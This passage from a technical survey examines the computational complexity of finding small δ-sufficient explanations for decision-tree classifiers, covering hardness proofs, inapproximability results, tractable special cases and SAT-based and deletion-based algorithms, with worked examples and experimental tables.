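Blanc and colleagues take their explanations from a decision tree that approximates the classifier, and they do not try to make the explanations as small as possible. Finding the smallest explanation is hard even when the classifier is itself a decision tree and we can see all of it. This is true although trees have a reputation as the most interpretable classifiers, and although the counting that makes circuits so hard to explain takes little time on a tree.

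The path an input takes through the tree explains the output, but often with more features than necessary. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) notes that a path can be arbitrarily longer than an exact reason, and that standard learning programs produce trees with such paths. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) adds that even exact reasons may be too large for a person to take in. The 2021 paper conjectured that minimum and subset-minimal δ-sufficient reasons are both NP-hard to find on trees. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proved both conjectures.

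### Counting completions leaf by leaf

For example, a tree with four features might test feature 1 first. If feature 1 is on, the tree outputs 1 only if features 2 and 3 are both on. If feature 1 is off, it outputs the value of feature 4. The instance has all four features on, so its class is 1. An explanation that fixes only feature 4 leaves eight completions.

| Leaf | Class | Free features on the path | Completions that reach it |
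|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on, 2 on, 3 on | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 1 on, 2 on, 3 off | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 1 on, 2 off | 0 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 1 off, 4 on | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 off, 4 off | 0 | none, as feature 4 rules it out | 0 |

The agreement probability is 5/8. In general, no completion reaches a leaf whose path contradicts a fixed feature. Every other leaf receives a fraction 2^(−u) of the completions, where u is the number of free features on its path. Summing these fractions over the leaves with the right class takes one pass through the tree, even if there are 2^700 completions. The method also works if the features are independent but not fair coins, because each free test then contributes the probability of its branch instead of 1/2.

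A set of k features is therefore a short certificate that a small δ-sufficient reason exists. As Izza and colleagues showed, this puts the decision problem in NP for trees, whereas it is NP^PP-complete for circuits. A binary search over k then finds the minimum size with logarithmically many calls to an NP oracle. Any remaining hardness must come from searching for a small δ-sufficient set.

### A minimum is hard to find at every threshold

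Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum δ-sufficient reason on decision trees for any fixed δ in (0, 1]. The case δ = 1 was already known from the reduction from dominating sets. For δ < 1, they build a new tree in which only exact reasons of the original tree reach δ.

The construction is simplest at δ = 1/2. We start with a tree T that has ten features and an instance of class 1, and we want to know whether the instance has an exact reason with at most three features. We build a new tree that first tests an added feature g, outputs 0 if g is off, and continues with T if g is on. While g is free, every set of features has half the agreement it had in T, so an exact reason now has agreement 1/2. Any other set had at least one exception among at most 1,024 completions, so its agreement is now at least 1/2,048 below 1/2. Fixing g doesn't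 help, because g is off in the instance and output 1 would become impossible.

This tree gives the instance class 0. To correct this, Arenas and colleagues put a chain of further features, all off in the instance, in front of the tree. The new tree tests these features one by one and moves to a copy of the original tree as soon as it finds one that is on. If all are off, it outputs 1. With 15 features in the chain, a set that fixes at most three of them raises the agreement by at most 1/4,096, which is too little to make up the shortfall of 1/2,048.

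For other thresholds, several features replace g. The tree reads them in order, stops at the first one that is on, and either continues with T or outputs 0, depending on the feature. With five features, continuing after the second and third gives probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, which is close to 2/5. The choice of features follows the binary digits of δ, so each extra feature can halve the error, and the small bonus from the chain makes up the remaining error. In the instance, the features that lead to T are off and the others are on, so fixing any of them never raises the agreement.

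The decision problem is also in NP, so it is NP-complete for every fixed δ. Allowing exceptions therefore does not change the complexity class of the minimum-size problem for trees, although it raised the known complexity for circuits.

### An easy task becomes hard

At δ = 1, deleting features one at a time finds a subset-minimal reason on trees in polynomial time. Relaxing this requirement makes the problem hard. Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it when δ is part of the input, unless P = NP.

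| Task on a decision tree | δ = 1 | δ part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the agreement of one set | polynomial | polynomial |
| Recognise a subset-minimal set | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal set | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Find a minimum set | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The deletion algorithm fails because agreement is not monotone, and Bassan and colleagues attribute the hardness to the same property. The earlier function that outputs 0 when exactly two of three features are on can be written as a decision tree with seven leaves. At δ = 0.6, the algorithm keeps all three features even though the empty set meets the threshold.

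Testing the removal of every pair of features, then every triple, would solve this small case, and each test takes only one pass through the tree. But a set of 30 features has more than a billion proper subsets. A proof of hardness needs trees where a smaller explanation can be reached only by removing many features at once, and where there is no quick way to find those features.

### From cliques to satisfied clauses

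Arenas and colleagues start from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph has k vertices that are all connected to one another. They translate it into a question about a formula with one variable per vertex and at most two literals per clause. Every variable starts with the value 1, and freeing a variable replaces its value with a coin flip. The question is whether one can free at least one variable without lowering the expected number of true clauses.

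This expected number is easy to calculate because it is the sum of the probabilities that the individual clauses are true. A clause with a true fixed literal contributes 1. Any other clause contributes 1/2 if it has one free literal and 3/4 if it has two on different variables.

One can assume that k is odd and that every vertex has at least k − 1 neighbours. Let e be the number of edges. The formula has three kinds of clauses:

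- "not x" for every vertex x, repeated once per neighbour of x but (k − 1)/2 times fewer. Freeing x gains half a clause for each copy.
- "x or not y" whenever x and y are neighbours, in both orders. Freeing x loses 1/2 if y stays fixed and 1/4 if y is free too.
- "x or y" for every pair that is not connected, repeated 4e times. Freeing both variables loses 1/4 for each copy, or e in total.

Let K be the set of freed vertices, and let r(x) be the number of neighbours that x has within K. Adding up the gains and losses, the expected number of true clauses changes by

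¼ · Σ (r(x) − (k − 1)) − e · (number of unconnected pairs in K),

where the sum runs over the vertices x in K. If K has fewer than k vertices, every r(x) is below k − 1 and the change is negative. If K contains an unconnected pair, the change is also negative, because the sum can contribute at most e/2 and the pair costs e. Only a clique of at least k vertices avoids a loss.

For a triangle with k = 3, the formula has nine clauses.

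| Variables freed | Expected true clauses |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
| one | 5.5 |
| two | 5.5 |
| all three | 6 |

The expected number returns to 6 only when all three variables are free. With a larger k, if the members of a clique are freed one by one, the expected number does not fully recover until the k-th is free.

The penalty for unconnected pairs is necessary. Without it, freeing all four vertices of a square, each of which has two neighbours, would also give a change of zero, although a square contains no triangle. With the penalty, the change is −8.

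### From clauses to a tree

A decision tree can choose a clause at random and evaluate it. The upper part of the tree is a complete binary tree with one leaf per clause and a new feature at every branching point. If these features are free, every clause is equally likely. Below each of its leaves, a small tree tests the one or two variables in that clause and outputs 1 if the clause is true. Hence

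agreement = expected number of true clauses / number of clauses.

The number of clauses has to be a power of two. For the triangle, adding seven clauses that are always true brings the total to 16. Fixing all three variables then gives agreement 13/16, as does freeing all three, while fixing one or two gives 12.5/16.

So it is NP-hard to decide whether a given set of fixed features has a proper subset with at least the same agreement, which makes recognising a subset-minimal set hard as well. This does not show that finding one is hard, because an algorithm could return a different subset-minimal set, perhaps one that fixes some of the features that choose the clause. We would then learn nothing about the graph from its answer.

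To prevent this, Arenas and colleagues change the tree so that only the formula's variables are worth fixing. They replace each clause-choosing feature with a pair of features. If the two have equal values, the tree continues as before. If the first is off and the second on, the tree outputs 0, and in the opposite case it outputs 1. The instance has the unfavourable combination, with the first off and the second on, so fixing either feature of a pair never raises the agreement.

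The instance must still have class 1, so the construction adds a long block of features that are all off in the instance. The tree outputs 1 if the whole block is off and all the formula's variables are 1. If at least two block features are on, it uses the construction with pairs. In all other cases, it outputs 0. Arenas and colleagues show that, with a long enough block and a suitable δ, no subset-minimal set contains any feature from the block or the pairs.

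Every possible answer is then a subset of the formula's variables. The proof sets δ so that the full set of variables qualifies, but a smaller set qualifies only if its agreement is at least as high. The graph has a clique of size k exactly when the algorithm returns fewer than all the variables.

The threshold depends on the graph, so δ has to be part of the input. The proof does not show that the task is hard at a fixed threshold such as 0.9. Arenas and colleagues left that question open, and it appears to be unanswered. The proof also needs an exact threshold. In the finished tree for the triangle, the pairs reduce the difference between 13/16 and 12.5/16 to that between roughly 0.520 and 0.518, which would hardly matter to a user. The argument does not establish whether subset-minimal sets stay hard to find when an algorithm may misjudge sets this close to δ.

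### Measuring exceptions differently

Before the hardness proof, Izza and colleagues had proposed a measure for which deletion does work. They limit the share of all inputs that agree with x on S but have a different class, rather than the share of completions with a different class. Fixing another feature can never add inputs to this group, so the measure is monotone and the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal set in polynomial time.

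The drawback is that adding any feature to S makes the limit easier to meet, whether or not the feature is relevant. With binary features, only one input in 32 agrees with x on five given features. Any five features therefore satisfy a limit of 0.05, even if every completion has the wrong class.

In a worked example, Izza and colleagues shrink an exact reason from five features to two. At most 2.73 per cent of all inputs share those two features but get a different prediction, and they conclude that the prediction holds for more than 97 per cent of the inputs that share the features. But only a quarter of all inputs share them, so the bound guarantees the prediction for only about 89 per cent of that quarter.

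Their experiments show the same weakness. With a limit of 0.05, their program's explanations had an average precision of 98 per cent on one data set but only 39 per cent on another, called kddcup. Anchors did worse on kddcup, at 23 per cent. On each of the five data sets, the program averaged at most 0.71 seconds per explanation, while anchors averaged up to 10.6 seconds.

### Monotone models

Deletion also works with the original measure if the model is monotone, meaning that turning a feature on never changes the output from 1 to 0. Suppose the instance has class 1. Fixing a feature that is off in the instance can only lower the agreement, so a subset-minimal set contains no such features. Fixing a feature that is on can only raise the agreement, so agreement is monotone among sets that contain only on features, and the usual argument for deletion applies. For class 0, the roles of on and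 off features are reversed.

A single pass may not find a subset-minimal explanation. One example is a majority vote of three features with the instance (1, 1, 0) and δ = 0.75. When all three features are fixed, dropping feature 1 or feature 2 lowers the agreement to 1/2, so the algorithm keeps both. It then drops feature 3 and is left with {1, 2}. But feature 1 alone has agreement 3/4, which meets the threshold. The version that Arenas and colleagues use starts again after every successful deletion and ends with a single feature.

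Each step requires an exact count, so the theorem covers monotone models for which counting is easy. These include monotone decision trees and monotone free binary decision diagrams, which resemble trees except that branches may rejoin. It does not cover linear models with non-negative weights, which are monotone but for which counting is #P-complete.

The tree in the dominating-set proof is not monotone, although Arenas and colleagues say it is and conclude that minimum exact reasons are still hard to find for monotone trees. Turning on the feature of one vertex can make the tree move on to another vertex that nothing dominates, which changes the output from 1 to 0.

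Finding a minimum exact reason is easy for monotone trees. Suppose the instance has class 1. Each leaf of class 1 gives a set of features that must be on along its path. If the instance has all of them on, the set is an exact reason, because turning every other feature off still leads to that leaf, and turning features on cannot change the class to 0. Every exact reason contains such a set, so the smallest of these sets is a minimum exact reason.

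Arenas and colleagues asked whether finding a minimum reason on monotone trees is hard for every fixed δ up to and including 1. At δ = 1, the answer is therefore no, unless P = NP. The argument does not carry over to lower thresholds, where a reason does not have to hold for every completion.

### Trees whose branches share few features

Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds even a minimum δ-sufficient reason under a second restriction, which is that the tree's split number is at most some constant c. Each node has a count of the features that the tree tests both in the subtree starting at that node and somewhere outside it, and the split number is the largest of these counts.

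The four-feature tree from the start of this section tests each feature in only one place, so its split number is 0. The algorithm works upwards from the leaves. For each subtree and each number of features one may fix, it records the best achievable agreement.

| Features one may fix | Subtree for 1 on | Subtree for 1 off | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/8 |
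| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To fill in the last column, the algorithm compares fixing feature 1 with leaving it free. Suppose it can fix only one feature. Fixing feature 1 leads to the first subtree with nothing left to fix, which gives 1/4. If feature 1 stays free, the result is the average of the two subtrees, and the algorithm can fix a feature in either one. Fixing one in the first subtree gives 1/2, and fixing one in the second gives 5/8, the best of the three options.

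At δ = 0.6, the minimum explanation is therefore {4}, even though the tree never tests feature 4 on this instance. It qualifies because half of all completions take the other branch, where feature 4 decides the class. This is a rather odd explanation of why the tree classified this input as it did, but it meets the definition.

If the two subtrees share features, the explanation must fix the same shared features in both. The algorithm then keeps a separate entry for each combination of shared features, up to 2^c per subtree and size. That is manageable for c = 10 but not for c = 40. A learned tree can easily test the same informative feature on many branches, so the split number may be large in practice. But it cannot exceed the number of features, so trees with a dozen features cause no difficulty.

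### When the explanation is small

People want explanations with only a few features, so it matters how the running time depends on the size k. With d features, trying every set of k takes on the order of d^k passes through the tree. The kddcup dataset has 41 features, which gives 749,398 sets for k = 5. A computer can check these quickly, but an image with 784 pixels has far too many sets to check.

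A better algorithm would be fixed-parameter tractable, with a running time that is some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of the input size. The function may grow very fast, but k would not appear in the exponent of d. Problems that are hard for the complexity classes W[1], W[2] and so on probably have no such algorithm. A W[2]-hard problem is at least as hard, in this sense, as hitting set, the problem of finding k elements that include at least one from each of several given sets.

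When δ = 1, an explanation on a decision tree is a hitting set, because for every leaf of the other class it must include at least one feature on which the path to that leaf differs from the instance. This places the problem in W[2]. Arenas and colleagues note that W[2]-hardness follows from their chain of reductions, so the running time of a search for a small explanation probably has an exponent that grows with k. They left open which class contains the problem when δ < 1, where an explanation may leave some of the wrong leaves reachable, and this question also appears to be unsettled.

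Finding a minimum explanation is also hard for models other than trees. Koriche and Bounia cite a proof that finding a minimum reason for monotone neural networks is W[2]-hard when parameterized by its size, even at δ = 1. In *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations*, Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider show that finding a smallest anchor for a black-box model is NP-hard in general, and they examine which restrictions make it fixed-parameter tractable.

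The number of leaves of the rarer class is a more helpful parameter. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, prove that finding a minimum exact reason is fixed-parameter tractable in this number. Suppose the rarer class is opposite to the instance's and has m leaves. An exact reason is then a hitting set, meaning its features together rule out all m leaves, so all that matters about a feature is which of those leaves it rules out. An algorithm can go through the features one by one and record, for each of the 2^m groups of leaves, the fewest features that rule out that group. With ten such leaves, there are only 1,024 groups, however many features the tree has. The argument does not extend directly to δ below 1, because whether a set of features is an explanation then also depends on how many completions reach each remaining leaf.

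Arenas and colleagues suggested getting around the hardness by using a satisfiability solver for the search or by giving up the guarantee of minimality. They also asked whether their results could be strengthened to rule out efficient approximation. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proved that this is possible for the minimum explanation size.

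## Decision trees: the smallest size cannot be approximated either

Finding a minimum δ-sufficient reason on a decision tree is NP-hard. Kozachinskiy showed that, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a reason at most twice the minimum size, or within any other useful factor of it. The limit is the same as for circuits, even though computing a set's agreement takes only one pass through a tree.

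The theorem compares two cases, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2:

- Some (1 − ε)-sufficient reason has at most d^ε features.
- Every ε-sufficient reason has at least d − d^ε features.

Unless satisfiability has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these two cases. For example, if ε is 0.25 and d is 10,000, ten features give an agreement of 0.75 in the first case, while in the second even an agreement of 0.25 requires at least 9,990 features. For any fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1, a polynomial-time algorithm with approximation factor d^(1−α) would distinguish the cases when d is large and ε is small enough, so the theorem rules out such algorithms under the same assumption.

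A quasi-polynomial running time, such as n^(log n), has an exponent that grows slowly with the input size n. For n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30, and 2^n is about 10^301. The theorem's assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP because satisfiability could have a quasi-polynomial algorithm even if it has no polynomial one.

### Why the circuit proof fails on trees

The proof for circuits puts a formula inside the classifier and relies on the difficulty of deciding whether any input makes the formula true. It does not work for trees, where the same question is easy to answer by looking for a leaf labelled 1 that some input can reach. Converting the formula into a tree does not help, since the tree can be exponentially larger than the formula.

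Kozachinskiy therefore asks how far one can raise the probability of output 1 by fixing some of a tree's features to 1. Fixing features to 0 is not allowed, because every feature of the instance will be 1. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because fixing the features on the path to any leaf labelled 1 would make the probability 1.

### Exactly one element from each set

The reduction starts from a version of the hitting-set problem. Given m sets of k elements each, the task is to choose elements so that every set contains exactly one chosen element. This is also a satisfiability problem in which each set is a clause, satisfied when exactly one of its variables is 1. Guruswami and Trevisan, in *The Complexity of Making Unique Choices*, studied how well one can approximate such problems.

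Kozachinskiy uses their result that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists where one choice satisfies every clause from lists where no choice satisfies more than a fraction slightly above 1/e (about 37 per cent). A random choice that sets each variable to 1 with probability 1/k does about as well, because it satisfies each clause with probability (1 − 1/k)^(k−1), which is slightly more than 1/e. Kozachinskiy's proof only requires the fraction in the hardness result to be at most one half.

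Each variable becomes a feature in the tree. Leaving the feature free means choosing the variable, and fixing it to 1 means not choosing it. A good explanation then leaves exactly one feature free in every clause.

### A tree for one clause

The tree for a clause with variables a, b and c reads these three features and an extra feature z. It outputs 1 if exactly one of a, b and c is 0, or if all three are 1 and z is 0.

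Suppose a and b are fixed to 1, while c and z are free, which leaves four equally likely completions. If c is 0, the tree outputs 1 for both values of z. If c is 1, it outputs 1 only when z is 0. Three of the four completions give output 1, so the probability is 3/4.

If only a is fixed, eight completions remain. Exactly one of b and c is 0 in four of them, and all four give output 1. In two others, b and c are both 1, and the one with z = 0 also gives output 1. The probability of output 1 is therefore 5/8.

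| Clause features fixed to 1 | Output 1 if z is free | Output 1 if z is fixed to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7/16 | 3/8 |
| one | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| two | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1/2 | 0 |

The tree would not work without the feature z, because when z is always 1, leaving two clause features free is as good as leaving one (last column).

For longer clauses, if t ≥ 1 clause features and z are free, the probability is t/2^t + 1/2^(t+1). This is 3/4 for t = 1, 5/8 for t = 2 and less for larger t. For any clause length, leaving exactly one clause feature and z free gives 3/4, and any other choice of free features gives at most 5/8.

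### Combining the clauses

The next tree, L, picks a clause at random by reading an odd number of new features, called selectors, and then runs that clause's tree. The danger is that an explanation could fix some selectors and so steer L towards clauses that the explanation satisfies.

L first checks whether most selectors are 0 or 1. If most are 0, L outputs 1 immediately. If most are 1, their values determine a clause, and L runs that clause's tree, which outputs 1 with probability at most 3/4. Fixing a selector to 1 makes the second case more likely and so lowers the upper bound on the overall probability that L outputs 1.

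If one choice satisfies every clause, the explanation leaves all selectors free and has exactly one free feature per clause. The probability of output 1 is then

1/2 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 7/8.

If no choice satisfies more than half of the clauses, the probability is always lower. With 1,000 clauses, L has 11 selectors, and 1,024 of their 2,048 settings lead to a clause. If the explanation fixes no selector, at least 500 of those settings lead to an unsatisfied clause, where the probability is at most 5/8 instead of 3/4. This lowers the total probability by at least 0.0305. If the explanation fixes one selector, the majority is 1 with probability 0.623 instead of 0.5, which lowers the upper bound on the total probability by 0.0308. Fixing more selectors lowers it further.

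The first loss is at least 1/128 for any number of clauses. The second loss shrinks as the number of clauses grows, because the majority vote gets larger and each selector has less influence on it. It is on the order of 1/√(log m) for m clauses, and is 0.022 with a million clauses and 21 selectors.

### Repeating the test

To widen this difference, the final tree runs many copies of L one after another, each with its own features. It outputs 1 if the share of copies that output 1 is at least 7/8 − g/2, where g is the difference between the two cases for a single copy. By Hoeffding's inequality,

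K = 2 ln(2/κ) / g²

copies are enough to raise the probability above 1 − κ in the first case and keep it below κ in the second. For κ = 0.05, this means about 7,900 copies for 1,000 clauses and 15,200 for a million. Since g is on the order of 1/√(log m), K is on the order of log m.

Each copy of L reads on the order of log m selectors and then k + 1 more features, where k is a constant, so its depth is O(log m). Running K copies in sequence gives depth O(log² m).

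A tree of depth O(log m) has at most 2^(O(log m)) leaves, which is polynomial in m. At depth O(log² m), the bound is m^(O(log m)), which is only quasi-polynomial. The size multiplies with each copy because a tree's branches never rejoin, so every leaf of the first copy needs its own version of all the later copies. A diagram whose branches could rejoin would only have to track how many copies had output 1, so its size would stay polynomial.

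Because the tree is so large, the reduction would turn a polynomial-time algorithm for trees into an algorithm for satisfiability that takes quasi-polynomial, not polynomial, time in the size of the original list of clauses. The tree is also much deeper than any tree in use, with a depth of more than 90,000 for 1,000 clauses.

### Is P ≠ NP enough?

Koriche and Bounia cite Kozachinskiy for the claim that approximating the size within d^(1−α) on trees is NP-hard, as does *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*. His proof does not show NP-hardness, and Subercaseaux and colleagues keep his original assumption when they restate the theorem. In 2025, Arenas and colleagues published a journal version of their decision-tree paper with Kozachinskiy as a co-author. Its abstract mentions only "a widely believed complexity hypothesis", which could mean either his original assumption or P ≠ NP.

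Changing the selectors removes the need for the stronger assumption. The original proof needs more and more copies because the penalty for fixing one selector in a large majority vote is so small. But fixing a few selectors is also useless if the clause stays random. The modified construction numbers the clauses in binary and makes each bit of the number the XOR of a group of selectors. If the groups come from a suitable linear error-correcting code, the number stays uniformly random even when an explanation fixes any tenth of the selectors. The construction still uses on the order of log m selectors, and finding the groups takes polynomial time.

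Now use Guruswami and Trevisan's result with 40 per cent in place of one half, and suppose no choice satisfies more than that share of the clauses. There are two possibilities:

- The explanation fixes at most a tenth of the selectors. The selected clause is then unsatisfied with probability at least 0.59, allowing for a slightly uneven division of the numbers among the clauses. The majority is 1 with probability at least 0.5, so both happen together with probability at least 0.09. This puts the total at least 0.09/8, or about 0.011, below 7/8.
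- The explanation fixes more than a tenth of the selectors. For large m, the majority is then almost certainly 1, and the total is at most slightly above 3/4.

The difference g therefore no longer shrinks as m grows. For κ = 0.05, about 61,000 copies are enough for any large number of clauses, so the depth is O(log m) and the tree has polynomial size. The reduction now runs in polynomial time, although the exponent is very large. With this change, the theorem holds whenever P ≠ NP, and the later papers' statement is correct.

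### From probability to size

So far, the number of fixed features has not mattered. The last step adds the same kind of block as the circuit proof. It replaces every leaf labelled 0 with a chain of tests that outputs 1 if every feature in the block is 1. The instance then has class 1, because all its features are 1.

Take a tree with 100 features and ε = 0.25. Suppose we know that either some choice of features to fix raises the probability of output 1 to at least 7/8, or every choice leaves it below 1/8. Kozachinskiy's formula for the length of the block is

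(100 + log₂(2/ε))^(1/ε) = 103⁴,

or about 112.6 million features.

In the first case, a set of at most 100 features gives an agreement of at least 7/8, which is more than the required 0.75. In the second case, if an explanation leaves three or more block features free, they are all 1 with probability at most 1/8. The original tree contributes less than another 1/8, so the agreement is below 0.25. Any 0.25-sufficient reason must therefore fix all but at most two of the 112.6 million block features.

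For other values of ε, the block is longer or shorter but still polynomial in the number of original features.

### The search is hard by itself

Computing agreement is already fast for decision trees, but by the theorem, no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest size within a factor of d^(1−α) on them unless P = NP. An approximation algorithm for all classifiers would also have to work on decision trees. Better sampling or counting therefore cannot remove the limit, because searching for the right set is hard even when agreement is fast to compute. Subercaseaux and colleagues remark that even if we knew the smallest set for a tree had exactly k features, there is no obvious way to find it that is better than trying every set of k features.

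Exact reasons on trees are much easier to approximate. They are hitting sets for the leaves of the other class, and *On Explaining Decision Trees* uses this connection to list the subset-minimal reasons. The standard greedy method for hitting sets repeatedly fixes the feature that rules out the most remaining leaves. Its result is at most 1 + ln r times the minimum size, where r is the number of leaves to rule out. For 1,000 leaves, this factor is less than 8.

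Allowing exceptions makes a guaranteed approximation much harder to compute on decision trees. The greedy guarantee holds because fixing another feature never brings back a leaf that is already ruled out. With exceptions, fixing another feature can lower the probability. In the three-variable clause with z free, fixing the first two clause features raises the probability from 7/16 to 5/8 and then to 3/4, but fixing the third lowers it to 1/2.

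Bassan and colleagues also found that the smallest size can be hard to approximate even when it is easy to check whether a set is sufficient. They prove that if the free features take their values from a single data point, no polynomial-time algorithm for neural networks or tree ensembles has a bounded approximation factor unless P = NP. They presumably mean a factor that does not grow with d, since returning all the features usually achieves a factor of d.

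With one data point, a minimum explanation for a single tree is easy to find. For each leaf of the right class, the path determines which features must keep the instance's values and which must take the data point's. The leaf that requires the fewest fixed features gives a minimum explanation. But when coin flips set the free features, many leaves contribute to the agreement, and fixing a feature can increase one leaf's contribution while reducing another's.

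Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026) show in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* that finding a minimum probabilistic explanation is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of leaves of the rarer class, which extends the earlier result for exact reasons. Features that appear in the same way on the paths to all those leaves are interchangeable, so a tree with few such leaves offers few different choices. This does not conflict with the inapproximability result, because the trees in that proof have many leaves of both classes. Computing a minimum explanation may therefore be feasible for a tree that flags a rare condition through five or ten leaves, even if the tree has thousands of leaves for the common class.

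## Algorithms that give up minimum size

Even on decision trees, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a δ-sufficient reason of nearly minimum size unless P = NP. Each method for computing probabilistic explanations gives up bounded running time, minimum size, control over the agreement probability, or the ability to explain an existing model.

### Leaving the search to a solver

Arenas and colleagues find explanations of minimum size, but their method has no useful limit on its running time. They encode whether x has a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features as a Boolean formula and pass it to a satisfiability solver. These solvers take exponential time on some formulas but are fast on many that arise in practice.

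For exact reasons on a decision tree, the formula is short. It has one variable per feature, which is true if the explanation fixes that feature, and one variable per node, which is true if some completion reaches that node. The clauses state that

- completions reach the root,
- if completions reach a node whose feature is free, they reach both of its children, and otherwise only the child on the instance's side,
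- no completion reaches a leaf of the other class,
- the explanation fixes at most k features.

Any satisfying assignment spells out an explanation. The number of clauses is on the order of dk plus the number of nodes.

If exceptions are allowed, the formula must also encode a count of completions. In the earlier four-feature tree, if the explanation fixes only feature 4, the two leaves of class 1 receive one and four of the eight completions. These counts are always powers of two, because the completions at a leaf can differ only in free features that its path does not test. The formula contains a circuit that adds 1 + 4 = 5 in binary and compares the sum with the required number, which at δ = 0.6 is 0.6 × 8 rounded up, or 5.

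This formula has on the order of d² clauses per node. For a tree with 500 leaves on images of 784 pixels, that is about 600 million clauses, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 32,000 for an exact reason of 40 pixels.

Arenas and colleagues tested the version with exceptions on 5-by-5-pixel images, using trees trained to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones. They doubled k until the solver found an explanation and then narrowed k down, because a single query with a large k can take most of the running time. For a tree with 50 leaves, the averages over three images were as follows.

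| δ | Pixels in the smallest explanation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.67 | 1.99 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 7.22 |
| 0.9 | 7.00 | 26.58 |
| 0.95 | 7.67 | 33.13 |
| 1 | 8.33 | 0.04 |

At δ = 0.95, allowing exceptions shortens the reason by less than one pixel, and the solver takes about 750 times as long as it does to find an exact reason. Even at δ = 0.6, it takes about 45 times as long.

The exact version also works on larger images. For 500-leaf trees that recognise the handwritten digit 1, the solver found smallest exact reasons for images of a 1 in 2.6 seconds, and these reasons averaged 43.6 pixels. For images of other digits, it took 0.5 seconds and the reasons averaged 5.8 pixels.

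Other software finds minimum δ-sufficient reasons on much larger inputs than 25 pixels. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) give running times for an earlier program on trees trained on eight standard data sets with 12 to 216 features. At δ = 0.9, its average time per explanation ranged from 0.35 to 16.35 seconds across the data sets. People can therefore explain ordinary trees even though the problem is NP-hard.

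### Dropping one feature at a time

Izza and colleagues wanted a faster method that would also handle random forests and binarized neural networks, whose weights and intermediate values are all −1 or 1. They look for a locally minimal set, which is a δ-sufficient reason that stops being δ-sufficient if any one feature is removed. Confirming this takes one check per feature, whereas confirming that a set is subset-minimal could require checking all its subsets.

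The algorithm can start from an exact reason provided by a solver. It estimates how much each feature matters, then goes through the features from least to most important, dropping each one if the estimated agreement without it is still at least δ.

One way to estimate the agreement is to sample completions. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that keeps the error within ε, except with a small probability. Izza and colleagues divide a total failure probability η among the run's checks, so the final set has an agreement of at least δ − ε with probability at least 1 − η. With 34 features, ε = 0.02 and η = 0.05, each check takes about 9,000 completions.

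The other way is to write the classifier as a Boolean formula and use ApproxMC, an approximate counter, to estimate the number of agreeing completions to within a factor of 1 + ε. Izza and colleagues describe this guarantee as stronger than that of sampling, but the two guarantees differ little when the agreement is near 1. At an agreement of 0.99, a factor of 1.1 leaves an uncertainty of about 0.1. Counting the completions that the classifier puts in the other class would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.001.

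Neither estimate limits the size of the result, and a locally minimal set can be far larger than necessary. Suppose a classifier with 20 features outputs 0 when exactly 19 of them are on, and 1 otherwise. The instance has all 20 features on, so its class is 1. If j features are free, then j of the 2^j completions have exactly one feature off, so the agreement is 1 − j/2^j.

| Free features | Agreement |
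|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.844 |
| 6 | 0.906 |
| 20 | 0.99998 |

At δ = 0.9, the full set of 20 features is locally minimal, because dropping any one of them lowers the agreement to 0.5. Yet the empty set has an agreement of 0.99998. To reach a smaller explanation, the algorithm would have to drop at least six features at once. Starting from an exact reason does not help, because the only exact reason contains all 20 features. With 1,000 features, the algorithm would return all 1,000, even though the empty set would be sufficient.

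For some kinds of model this cannot happen. On linear models, for instance, every locally minimal set is also subset-minimal.

The order of deletion also affects the explanation's size. Izza and colleagues give a small tree with three features and an instance for which feature 3 alone is enough at δ = 0.7. If the algorithm tries to delete feature 3 first, it succeeds, because features 1 and 2 together have an agreement of 0.75. It must then keep both, since their separate agreements are only 0.6 and 0.5625. The result is subset-minimal but has twice as many features as the minimum.

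Izza and colleagues' algorithm goes through the features only once. The earlier majority vote example showed that a single pass does not guarantee even a locally minimal set. Restarting after every deletion would guarantee one, but it raises the number of checks from d to as many as d(d + 1)/2.

In practice, deletion works well on trees. On the eight data sets, its explanations averaged at most 0.2 features more than the minimum explanations. On one data set they averaged 5.3 features instead of 5.4, which is impossible for exact results, so some sets just under the threshold may have been accepted because of sampling. Deletion was also faster on all eight, with average times between 0.13 and 2.06 seconds, although the text of the paper calls the minimum method faster. Izza and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on trees in which 99.8 per cent of the explanations from deletion were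 subset-minimal. Classifiers like the one with 20 features therefore seem to be rare among trained trees.

Izza and colleagues had no minimum explanations for forests and binarized networks, so they compared their results with exact reasons. They tested forests on 17 data sets at δ = 0.95, using sampling, and networks on seven pairs of handwritten digits at δ = 0.99, using ApproxMC.

| Data set | Exact reason: features | Seconds | With exceptions: features | Seconds |
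|---|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere (forest) | 21.5 | 0.06 | 2.9 | 6.59 |
| german (forest) | 12.3 | 0.36 | 3.2 | 5.40 |
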